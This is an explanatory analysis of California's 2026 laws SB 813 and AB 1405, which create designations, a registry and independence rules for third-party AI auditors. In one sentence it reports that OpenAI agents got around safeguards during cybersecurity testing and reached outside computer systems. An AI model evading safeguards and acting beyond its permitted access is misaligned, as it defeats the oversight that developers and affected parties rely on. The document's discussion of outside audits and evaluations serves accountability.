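# California's 2026 laws on third-party AI auditors: SB 813 and AB 1405

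## What did California enact, and what does an AI auditor do?

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that regulate outside auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) but do not require AI companies to hire them. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers specialist organizations that assess the risks of AI. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers auditors who check whether companies have the safeguards and procedures that California law requires. Newsom presented the laws' standards as the first in the nation, according to the summary of his release in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), and called on the federal government to write national rules.

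SB 813 became law as Chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes. It creates a state designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization that falls short. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the findings to the Legislature. Each designated organization files a yearly report on its standards and methods.

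AB 1405, Chapter 178, creates a public registry of AI auditors and requires auditors to register in order to conduct a "covered AI audit". According to the bill text on CalMatters, the agency must run the registry on its website, charge annual fees no higher than the reasonable cost of the scheme, and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. Registered auditors must meet independence, reporting and record-keeping requirements. The registry must also display a prominent notice that registration is not a state endorsement.

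The agency in both laws is the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* notes is a standing part of the state government. It houses the Department of Technology, which is already responsible for listing the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to buy. GovOps will designate IVOs and register auditors, but neither law gives it the job of auditing companies' AI. Private firms, nonprofits and universities will do that.

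### Audits, in-house tests and model evaluations

An audit checks an organization's conduct or records against a standard set beforehand and ends in a report. In a financial audit, an accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules and gives an opinion on whether they match. In an AI audit, the standard may be a statute, an industry norm or the company's own written commitments, and the evidence may be documents, interviews, logs or the software's behavior.

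People were auditing automated systems before current AI technology existed. In its analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other carriers in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president did not deny it and called the preference "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". The committee also cites a 2016 examination by the news organization ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts which offenders will commit further crimes. ProPublica found that COMPAS rated Black people as 77% more likely to reoffend than white people after controlling for factors such as age and prior crimes. Another of the committee's examples is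 from 2020, when Twitter users noticed that an automatic photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones, and women over men.

Twitter later confirmed the cropping problem in its own tests. AI developers do a great deal of such testing, and they have the best access to their systems and usually the best knowledge of them. But they also have a product to sell, and the staff who find a problem answer to the managers who want to release it. In a third-party audit, an outside body does the checking. Bauer-Kahan defended her bill on this ground in a statement that Ramos quoted in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." The argument had extra force that month because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and reached outside computer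 systems. MLex (2026) connected the episode to policymakers' waning trust in self-assessment.

An outsider who can see only what customers see may learn little, though, because companies hold the design of most AI systems as a trade secret. The committee says that anyone can verify that a calculator adds two numbers correctly, but that it is close to impossible to work out from the results alone how an admissions algorithm weighs essays against grades.

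Another distinction, between auditing what a company does and testing what its model does, matters more for reading the two laws, and public discussion often blurs it. Suppose a developer's written safety procedure requires a team to run a set of hacking tests before each release, a named executive to sign off on the results, and the release to stop if the model scores above a limit. An auditor of the company's controls checks whether staff followed this procedure, and might do so without using the model at all. She compares the dates on the test logs with the release date, looks for the signature, interviews the executive and checks whether anyone overrode the limit.

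In a model evaluation of the same product, the evaluator starts by giving the model some vulnerable software and asking for a working attack, then records how often the model succeeds and with how much help. The result measures the model's ability, and the evaluator may not know that the company has a written procedure.

An audit and an evaluation can reach different results. If the tests in the procedure are too easy, a company can follow every step, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. Another company might skip every step and release a model too weak to hurt anyone. An auditor would fail that company, but an evaluator would find nothing alarming. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was asking largely for evaluations when he called in a June 2026 essay for compulsory outside testing of large models for their risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons,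 loss of control and automated research. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the essay at length.

### What counts as a covered AI audit

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to comply with California law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) also reported this definition.

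California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If the hacking-test procedure in the earlier example belongs to such a framework, checking that the developer followed it looks like a covered AI audit. Hiring a security firm to see whether the model can write attack code, without assessing legal compliance, does not look like one. The same check of logs and signatures also would not count if a company had adopted its procedure voluntarily and no state law required it to follow that procedure.

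Auditing a company's controls can involve technical testing, and neither law separates the two activities. For example, a filter that blocks requests for attack code is plainly a "system" that a company has implemented for its model, and the obvious way to audit it is to try to get past it. The definition of AI is also broad. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which would include software that sorts job applications as well as the largest chatbots.

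SB 813 fits the shared definition awkwardly. An IVO is designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which is closer to an evaluator's work than to a controls auditor's. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* similarly described the aim as an independent way to find out whether safeguards work as intended. The law also states that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register with GovOps. Yet it defines an IVO as a type of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who conducts a "covered audit". The final text doesn't define that term, only "covered AI audit". The term is probably left over from an earlier version, since the one the Assembly committee analyzed in July defined "covered audit" more broadly, to include assessments against an advanced safety standard as well as checks of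 legal compliance. GovOps will have to decide how much legal-compliance work, if any, it expects from an organization that mainly tests models.

It seems clear that an IVO must also register under AB 1405 if it wants to sell covered AI audits after the start of 2029. The registration rule does not appear to apply to an IVO that only measures what models can do.

### The timetable

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). GovOps then has until 1 January 2028 to produce the application requirements, designation criteria and suspension procedures. The law sets no date for the first designation. An IVO's first annual report can come no sooner than twelve months after its designation, so if GovOps takes until the deadline, no IVO will file one before 2029.

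AB 1405's dates fall a year later. GovOps has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, set the fees and create the misconduct channel. On that day, the ban on unregistered covered audits begins and GovOps starts issuing registration numbers. Unless the agency takes applications in advance, auditors with work in progress could briefly be unable to continue it lawfully.

Companies can already commission independent tests of their AI or of their oversight practices, as CIO Dive pointed out. For more than two years after the signing, anyone may sell them a compliance audit without registering under AB 1405.

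### Audits remain voluntary

Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 expressly states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or submit to a covered AI audit in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. AB 1405 has no matching clause, but its duties fall on auditors and public bodies, and none requires a developer to commission an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework".

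The laws do not require AI companies to undergo audits, though some press coverage suggested that they do. CBS News ran the story by Ramos under a headline that described the new laws as "requiring independent audits", but the story itself describes only a framework and a registry. Ramos also wrote that the laws are meant to prevent AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. That may be the hope, but companies can still choose to remain solely responsible. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, referred to California's "new audit requirements", which is accurate only for the requirements on auditors. The same article mentions an Illinois law of July 2026 that does require major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

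Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* incorrectly reports that SB 813 establishes a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Legislators removed the commission from the bill on 24 August, more than two weeks before the signing.

The best argument against calling the scheme voluntary comes from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed SB 813 and whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In its letter of 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the association accepted that the amended bill required no company to be audited. But when someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact of an audit to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The association predicted "substantial practical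 pressure for companies to obtain audits defensively", and asked for a guarantee that nobody could use the absence of an audit to prove negligence. The final law does not contain that guarantee and provides only that failure to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. Whether that pressure appears, and how strong it is, will depend on how courts apply the audit clause and on whether insurers or large customers start asking for audits.

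The laws regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that they are a first step in building the infrastructure for audit requirements that may come later. In her view, qualified auditors would then already be at work when a mandate arrived. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had observed that several California bills had proposed independent AI audits and that none had yet become law. The Business Software Alliance wants legislators to decide first which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit of them should examine, and only then to regulate the auditors. This objection has some merit, since the right qualifications for an auditor depend on what the auditor is supposed to check. But if a mandate came before there were competent auditors, companies would have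 to accept whatever audits were available.

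## How will the state choose independent verification organizations under SB 813?

GovOps still has to write the rules for choosing IVOs. SB 813 lists what an application must contain and what the agency must consider, and leaves most of the rest to the agency. The statutory deadline for the rules is 1 January 2028, but nine days after signing the bill, Newsom set an earlier one. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires GovOps to finish and publicly post the application requirements, procedures and criteria by 1 May 2027. That is only four months after the law takes effect, though the agency can start earlier.

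### What an applicant must submit

Any "AI auditor" may apply. The bill text on CalMatters defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation that conducts audits on behalf of a third party. A single consultant could therefore apply, as could an accounting firm or a university laboratory. A developer's own safety team apparently could not, at least for work on its employer's models.

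GovOps must require each applicant to present qualifications that demonstrate its competence and to provide enough information for GovOps to judge it against the designation criteria. The applicant must also name the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and attach whatever documents GovOps needs to check that the application is accurate.

A nonprofit that measures whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, for example, would list its engineers' experience and earlier projects in its application. It would also describe its methods, including the attack exercises it gives a model, the tools the model can use and how it scores an unfinished attack. GovOps could ask for contracts, test logs or references to confirm that the nonprofit had done this work. The description of methods is probably the most useful part, since two evaluators can reach opposite conclusions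 about the same model if one gives it more time or better tools.

The law provides for no application fee, though an earlier version would have allowed one. It sets no deadline for GovOps to respond to applications and no procedure for appealing a rejection. Designations have no fixed term. Unless GovOps adds an expiry date, an organization keeps its designation until the agency revokes it.

### The four criteria

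GovOps must consider, "at a minimum", an applicant's ability to assess AI risks, its technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses.

GovOps must judge whether the applicant can assess the risks that an AI system poses and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment. An IVO must also employ or "otherwise engage" people with sufficient technical expertise, and GovOps will have to decide how much is sufficient. A small organization could presumably qualify by hiring specialists for each project, such as a biologist for a test on biological weapons.

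GovOps must consider all four criteria "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". Read narrowly, this phrase covers only systems that people already use, but to prevent a dangerous release, an evaluator has to test the model beforehand. The four criteria are a minimum, so GovOps can add one on testing before release.

Under the conflict-of-interest criterion, an IVO must identify and manage potential conflicts and ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. It may accept payment from the party it is assessing "at reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results.

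For example, a developer may pay an IVO $300,000 for a month of testing, whatever the tests show, but may not promise another $50,000 for a clean report or withhold half the fee until the model passes. The wording also seems to forbid paying the IVO for each flaw it finds, a common arrangement in computer security, because that payment also depends on the results.

"Reasonable market rates" will be hard to apply while so few organizations do this work. The treatment of payment in kind is also unresolved. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, into a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which developers bill for model use, and OpenAI paid for the credits. GovOps will have to say whether such credits count as payment or only as access.

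To meet the independence criterion, an IVO must not depend on the assessed party or its affiliates for its operations or management, and that party must not control the IVO's conclusions or recommendations. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies can help secure this independence. An organization would have difficulty qualifying if a developer supplied its managers or could rewrite its findings before others read them.

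The law requires GovOps to "consider" these matters, so the agency could in principle designate an applicant that is weak on one of them. But the law forbids IVOs outright from accepting fees that depend on the result.

The Business Software Alliance found the criteria far too loose. In an August letter, it pointed out that applicants need no minimum experience, record of comparable work, accreditation from a recognized body or independent validation of their methods. It also complained that the bill gave GovOps no meaningful criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks are technically sound.

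This describes the statute correctly. An applicant that measured hacking skill with badly outdated puzzles could disclose that and still satisfy the wording on methods. But GovOps can add every requirement on the association's list, and it is harder to decide which ones it should add. Requiring a long record of AI assessments would shut out most newcomers in such a young field. Requiring validated methods is easier to defend, because a new organization can submit its tests for checking as readily as an old one.

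### Working groups and existing standards

GovOps may not write the criteria alone. The working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies are meant to gather stakeholders' views on which standards to identify and how to develop and revise the procedures, requirements and criteria.

The law gives no reason for requiring the companies to be competitors. Presumably, rivals will stop each other from building the criteria around one company's favorite tests. They have less reason to resist anything that suits them all, such as cheap and predictable assessments, so opposition on those points will have to come from the safety experts. The experts' influence will depend on GovOps, because the law does not set the number of seats or how they are filled.

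Other interested parties have no guaranteed seat. GovOps must consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of groups, including auditors, universities, startups, companies that use AI, consumer and labor organizations, and standards bodies. The list also includes IVOs, so the first organizations designated could later advise on the criteria for admitting their competitors. The agency must report the working groups' findings to the Legislature but has no deadline.

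GovOps must also align its procedures and criteria, "to the extent practicable", with existing professional and regulatory standards for audit and assurance (assurance is an independent opinion on whether someone's claims are reliable). While developing the criteria, it must identify and consider published standards and good practices from governments, standards bodies, auditors, AI companies and independent experts. Where practicable, it must also avoid duplicate work by accepting reports already prepared for substantially similar requirements. For instance, if an accreditation body has examined an applicant's conflict-of-interest policy, GovOps might accept that body's report instead of doing its own review.

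The Business Software Alliance wanted a stronger duty for GovOps, which the law does not require to conform to international standards or explain when California should depart from them. The association fears that the state will end up with its own rules. It noted that a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission has already published more than 20 standards related to AI.

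Divergence is a real danger, but there is less settled practice to diverge from than that number suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best current third-party assessments of AI lack key features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception. GovOps has to look for and consider published frameworks of this kind. The agency could probably adopt much of financial auditors' existing practice on independence and record-keeping, but financial auditing has no comparable rule for how hard an evaluator must try before reporting that a model cannot do something.

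It is also unclear how formal the process must be. An earlier version of the bill had a commission write the standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which involves public notice, comments and court review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that McNerney might tie the adoption of standards to that process. The final law does not mention the act. Full notice and comment would give outsiders a proper chance to object, but GovOps would struggle to complete it before May.

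### No date for the first designation

SB 813 sets no date for the first designation and does not expressly require GovOps to designate anyone. Section 8898.1 of the Government Code starts with the 2028 deadline and then lists the agency's duties, which are to develop, publish, review and align various requirements, but designating an organization is not among them. The power to designate appears only in the definition of an IVO, and the rest of the law is written as if the agency has that power.

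Only the requirements, procedures and criteria are due by 2028, so GovOps could meet every deadline in SB 813 without designating any organization. Some coverage missed this. Stan, for example, described SB 813 as a bill "to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028".

GovOps is unlikely to design an application process and then ignore the applications, and a court might well order it to decide on one that it had left unanswered. Slowness is a more realistic worry, since the agency could take a year over each applicant without missing a statutory deadline.

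Newsom's order leaves the gap open because it sets a date for posting the criteria but none for using them. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state. Newsom will have left office by May. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes over in January and has promised to move quickly on AI legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). If Becerra withdrew the order, GovOps would again have until 2028.

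The agency's most visible work since the signing has been a report, required by the same order, on how to strengthen California's AI safety laws. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report on 18 November. GovOps had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and a group of experts that included Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. This group does not seem to replace the working groups in SB 813, because none of these four was included as an engineer from an AI company. GovOps will need to bring in engineers from at least two competing companies, and soon if they are to influence the criteria due in May.

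### Must an IVO audit legal compliance?

The law awkwardly defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, which matters most to organizations that only test models. Section 8898.4 excuses them from compliance audits, but only to "register with the agency", while the rest of the law uses the term "designation".

The bill's history explains most of this. In July the Assembly committee described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors" that would judge whether an AI system went beyond the legal minimum, while ordinary auditors checked whether it met that minimum. Later amendments removed the two levels of standards but kept the idea that an IVO is more than an ordinary auditor. The marked-up versions on CalMatters show that legislators replaced "registered" with "designated" in the passages about IVOs, but they seem to have overlooked "register" in section 8898.4.

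Read literally, the definitions would bar the nonprofit with the cyberattack exercises from becoming an IVO unless it also performed compliance audits. That would exclude organizations with the expertise the designation is meant to recognize, and it would make the sentence in section 8898.4 pointless. The better reading is that GovOps may designate an organization that only tests models. Applicants would be wise to ask the agency to state in the criteria that such organizations qualify, because a rival could otherwise argue that their designation was invalid.

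An IVO that only tests models apparently falls outside AB 1405, so the criteria GovOps writes under SB 813 would be the only safeguard of its honesty.

### Reporting and removal

An IVO sends an annual report to GovOps and the Legislature. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods, describes any changes in its governance or funding relevant to conflicts of interest or independence, and lists any changes to the information in its application. Since the application names the IVO's benchmarks, the report should show whether the IVO has changed them. The IVO may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material, but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original information for five years.

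The report covers the IVO but not the AI it has assessed. An IVO does not have to list its customers, say how many assessments it has done or describe its findings. An IVO that approved every model it assessed could file much the same report as one that found serious faults in half of them.

GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, and these must allow it to consider six matters:

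- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The July version of the bill included the first five but not cybersecurity. Adding it makes sense because an evaluator may hold details of a developer's defenses or have access to an unreleased model, and might be easier to steal from than the developer.

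GovOps may struggle to find out about misconduct. IVOs do not send it their assessments, so it would not routinely see a misleading one. The law does not expressly let GovOps inspect an IVO's files after designation, and it provides no fines as a lesser penalty than suspension. GovOps would depend largely on complaints, lawsuits and journalists to learn of misconduct. It could make access to an IVO's files a condition of designation, which the law seems to allow.

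### What designation is worth

Designation gives an organization little more than a title. SB 813 reserves no work for IVOs, and anyone may still test AI models in California and sell the results. An IVO gains no right to examine a company's models. The clause that makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit does not require the audit to have been performed by an IVO.

The title could still be valuable. The Business Software Alliance warned that a state designation can "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", which is why it wanted stricter qualifications. A hospital choosing between two AI products has little means of judging the people who tested them, so it might choose the product whose tester was designated by the State of California.

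The law includes a disclaimer meant to limit this effect. GovOps must state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model, and section 8898.4 repeats that the state endorses none. The disclaimer does not cover the IVOs, whose expertise the state vouches for by designating them. Although a developer could not truthfully advertise that California had approved its model, it could advertise that a state-designated organization had assessed it, and many customers would not notice the difference. SB 813 also does not require GovOps to publish a list of IVOs, so customers will be able to check such a claim easily only if the agency decides to post one.

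Organizations may also want the IVO designation because later laws could require developers to use IVOs. Newsom's order asked GovOps to consider placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations, and the November report recommends compulsory independent oversight. If the Legislature mandates such oversight and assigns it to IVOs, the first organizations to be designated would be well placed to get the work.

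## What must a registered auditor do under AB 1405?

An ordinary AI auditor joins the AB 1405 registry by filing information and paying an annual fee. Unlike an IVO, it does not have to convince GovOps of its expertise. The chaptered text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires no examination or minimum experience, and it does not expressly let GovOps reject an applicant who files all the required information. Most of the law's requirements begin after registration, when the auditor takes on a client.

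In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA objected that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Legislators later added a competence rule and expanded the independence rules, but still put almost no limits on who can enter the profession.

### What an auditor files and what the state publishes

An auditor must give GovOps its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts covered AI audits, and any relevant certifications or accreditations. It must also describe itself and its services in no more than 500 words.

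The most informative part of the filing will probably be the auditor's standard operating procedure. It must refer to the standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of the auditor's methods. For example, a firm that claims its tests catch 95% of discriminatory hiring decisions must explain where that figure comes from. A firm that makes no such claims doesn't have to provide this explanation, so the rule does more to discourage unsupported claims than to ensure that methods are sound.

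The auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure as long as the redactions are reasonable. Under SB 813, an IVO has to justify each redaction in its annual report and keep the original information. AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to do either, so GovOps might never learn what an auditor removed.

From 2029, GovOps must publish each auditor's filing and registration number. Auditors must display the number on all advertising for covered audits, so a company that receives a sales pitch can look up the auditor. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, supported the bill partly because it would let companies that had never commissioned an audit find auditors' experience and qualifications in one place. Auditors have 90 days to report a change that materially affects their entry, so some entries will be out of date.

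The registry will be less useful for spotting bad auditors. GovOps must keep misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and must share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It does not have to publish them or list the auditors it has removed. Keeping raw complaints private is defensible, since a rival could file false ones, but that reason does not apply to complaints GovOps has investigated and upheld.

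### The audit report and the ten-year record

A registered auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, to the extent they are available. An auditor may find many such standards for a bank's lending software but few for a frontier developer's safety procedures, in which case it would have to rely more on its own judgment.

At the end of the audit, the auditor must give the auditee a report that contains:

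- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis
- for each deficiency, a description of measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate
- a description of whether the auditee has put in place and followed its internal safety standards and protocols, as far as they fall within the scope
- the limitations of the audit, including anything in the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
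- a signed and dated statement that the auditor conducted the audit in accordance with AB 1405

The audit report's section on limitations may prove the most valuable. Suppose a developer lets an auditor see the safety tests for three model releases but withholds the logs for a fourth. AB 1405 requires the auditor to disclose the gap. Without this rule, the auditor could write a favorable report on the three and not mention the fourth. The developer can still get around the rule by agreeing at the outset on an audit of only three releases, because the report has to describe omissions only within the agreed scope. A careful reader would therefore compare that scope with what the company sells.

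The list does not expressly include a verdict on whether the auditee complied with the law. The results would normally include one, but an auditor might report only that an executive signed off on three of the four releases in time, and leave the legal conclusion to the company's lawyers. The signed statement doesn't provide a verdict either, since it covers the auditor's conduct, not the auditee's.

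For at least ten years, the auditor must keep everything it gave the auditee under the law and the documentation needed to show the basis of its results. A lawsuit over harm from a model could still be running long after the developer has retired it. A Senate analysis on the CalMatters page describes audits as creating a "paper trail" that shows whether a company exercised reasonable care. The auditor has no duty to file these records with the state, and the law names no recipient for the report except the auditee.

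### The independence rules

A registered auditor must turn down a covered AI audit if an investment, commercial contract, job or other interest or connection "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Owning a large stake in the developer would plainly break the rule. It is less clear whether a firm could also sell the developer unrelated staff training, and the answer might depend on how much of the firm's income came from that contract. AB 1405 does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, as SB 813 does, but a bonus for a clean report would surely be an impairing interest.

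Auditors may not evaluate their own work. The ban covers any system, process, control or assessment that the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee, and it has no time limit. A firm that wrote a developer's safety procedure in 2027 cannot audit that procedure in 2035.

This rule can conflict with the duty to recommend fixes. If an auditor suggests that release software should block any launch without an executive's signature, and the developer builds that control, next year's audit will cover something the auditor proposed. A recommendation in a legally required report probably does not count as material design. That argument weakens as the recommendation becomes more detailed, however, so auditors have a reason to describe what a control should achieve and leave the design to the developer.

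An individual conducting the audit also may not seek, solicit, negotiate for or accept employment with the auditee while participating in it. The restriction ends when that person's participation ends, although an earlier draft would have continued it for a year. Because an auditor can apply for a job with the developer right after finishing the audit, the hope of being hired could still soften the report as much as negotiating during the audit would.

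The law also sets a waiting period for people who move from an auditee to an audit firm. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, during the preceding 12 months, the auditee employed that person in a position with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. An Assembly committee proposed a broader version in 2025 to keep covered audits free of conflicts of interest. The final rule lets a firm assign a former employee of the auditee whose old job had nothing to do with the subject of the audit.

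Auditors must also exercise independent, objective and impartial judgment when planning, conducting and reporting on an audit. An audit team must together have the knowledge and skills the audit requires, so a firm can pair a lawyer who knows the statute with an engineer who knows the model. Auditors must follow any further professional standards that GovOps adopts.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 1405, called the requirements in the 2025 version "very basic" and a starting point. The final rules are more detailed but still rely heavily on words such as "reasonably" and "materially". GovOps can clarify these terms through regulations. AB 1405 expressly subjects those regulations to notice and comment, a process SB 813 does not mention.

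### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer called Larkspur hires an audit firm called Ridgeline in June 2029 to check whether Larkspur followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Ridgeline has no accounting license. It wants to use Ortiz, who left Larkspur eight months earlier, and Webb, who helped design Larkspur's controls, on the audit.

Ridgeline must be on the registry before it offers to do the audit. Its entry should list SB 53 among the laws it audits under. If this is its first SB 53 audit, it has 90 days to update the entry.

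Whether Ridgeline can assign Ortiz to the audit depends on her old job. If she ran the hacking tests that Larkspur's framework requires before each release, Ridgeline cannot assign her, because she held material responsibility for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. If she sold subscriptions, the 12-month rule does not bar her. If she still owns Larkspur shares, it is unclear whether they count under the rule on impairing interests, because that rule refers to "the auditor", which here means Ridgeline. Ridgeline would be wise to leave her out or have her sell the shares, since it must ensure impartial judgment either way.

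The bar on Ortiz lasts only four more months. If the audit were still running in October, Ridgeline could apparently assign her to it, even to examine releases from when she ran the tests. That would undermine the purpose of the rule against evaluating one's own work, but its wording might not prevent it, because Ridgeline did not do the work itself. Ortiz did it as Larkspur's employee.

The same distinction matters more for Webb. If he designed the controls in 2027 as a Ridgeline consultant, they are Ridgeline's own work and the firm is disqualified from auditing them, even if it takes Webb off the team. Ridgeline could perhaps audit other parts of the framework if the agreed scope excluded Webb's controls and Ridgeline disclosed the exclusion in its report.

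If Webb instead designed the controls as a Larkspur employee and left three years ago, the 12-month rule no longer applies to him. Read literally, the ban on auditing one's own work does not apply either, because Ridgeline is the auditor and it designed nothing. The ban would apply if Webb were auditing alone under his own registration, since he would then be the auditor. GovOps could close this gap with a regulation that treats each team member's past work as the auditor's own. Until then, Ridgeline's best reason to keep Webb from auditing the controls he designed is its general duty of impartial judgment.

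Without Ortiz and Webb, Ridgeline must check that the rest of the team is competent to do the audit. This could be difficult because much of the field's expertise is concentrated in a few companies. Ridgeline may still interview both of them as witnesses, because the restrictions apply only to people who perform the audit.

Halfway through the audit, Larkspur's head of safety offers Ridgeline's lead auditor a job. The law does not forbid the offer, but the auditor may not discuss terms or accept while she works on the audit. She must first either leave the audit team or deliver the report.

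The audit finds that an executive signed off on one release two days late, and Larkspur refuses to hand over the logs for another. Ridgeline's report must include the late signature and, if appropriate, a way to prevent a repeat. It must also disclose that Larkspur withheld the logs. If Ridgeline delivers the report in September 2029, it must keep the report and the supporting evidence until at least September 2039.

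### The separate track for accountants

Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's rules on independence and audit reports by following their own profession's rules. This applies to anyone with a current license from the California Board of Accountancy, accounting firms with a permit from the board, and accountants from other states who hold a "practice privilege", which allows them to practice in California (California Board of Accountancy, 2025).

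These accountants must follow California's accountancy law and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the national professional body. (In an attestation, an accountant examines someone else's claims and reports on whether they are reliable.) Their audit reports must still cover the subjects that AB 1405 requires. They must also register, pay the fee, display their number, keep records for ten years and follow the whistleblower rules.

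The track covers employees of a firm with an accounting permit when they act within the scope of that permit. A data scientist at a large accounting firm can therefore work under the accountants' code, while one doing the same job at Ridgeline works under AB 1405's list. If Ridgeline held an accounting permit, whether Ortiz and Webb could join the audit would depend on the accountants' rules.

Future rules could widen the difference. Accountants automatically satisfy a list of duties that includes obeying new GovOps standards on independence and conduct. If GovOps required auditors in 2030 to wait a year before joining an auditee, the standard would bind Ridgeline but apparently not an accounting firm that followed its own code.

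The accounting profession had lobbied for this kind of treatment. In *California Counts on California CPAs* (2026), CalCPA, the state's association of certified public accountants, described the profession's existing licensing, ethics and oversight as a "plug-and-play framework" for checking AI and urged legislators not to rely on providers without comparable rules. The Board of Accountancy had warned in 2025 that AB 1405 could lead to overlapping regulation of the people performing the audits. CalMatters lists the board among the bill's opponents, but the Senate's list of opponents from 25 August 2026 does not include it. Amendments made that day added the accountants' track, which may well have met the board's objection.

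There is a good case for exempting accountants on independence, because they have worked under detailed conflict-of-interest rules for generations and a second set would add costs without an obvious benefit. The case is weaker on technical skill, because an accounting license is not evidence that its holder can tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was too easy. The professional code requires competence, so an accounting firm would have to bring in people who can, but the Board of Accountancy would judge whether it had done so.

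The California Board of Accountancy licenses and disciplines accountants (Lockhart, 2026, *California Board of Accountancy Kicks Off 2026 with New Leadership, Policy Actions*). If GovOps determines that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify the accountant and the board in writing. The board then investigates under its existing procedures and reports its findings and any resulting action to GovOps.

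The law is unclear about how GovOps should reach its determination, because GovOps's power to investigate applies "except as provided" for accountants. GovOps might have to rely on the complaint alone. It can apparently still remove an accountant from the registry, since the removal clause covers every registered auditor, but it may hesitate to do so if the board has found nothing wrong.

The board also works closely with the profession on AI. In CalCPA's *Shaping the Future of the CPA Profession*, the board's executive officer, Dominic Franzella, describes working with the association to educate legislators about how accountants approach AI. This relationship is a reason to watch how the board handles its first AI complaints, though it isn't evidence of lax discipline.

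### Complaints and removal

Any individual can report a registered auditor through the GovOps website, including an employee of the auditor, the auditee or a competitor. GovOps may then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs, but it does not have to. Its power begins "upon receiving a report", so it apparently cannot open an investigation without one, though nothing seems to stop a GovOps employee from filing a report.

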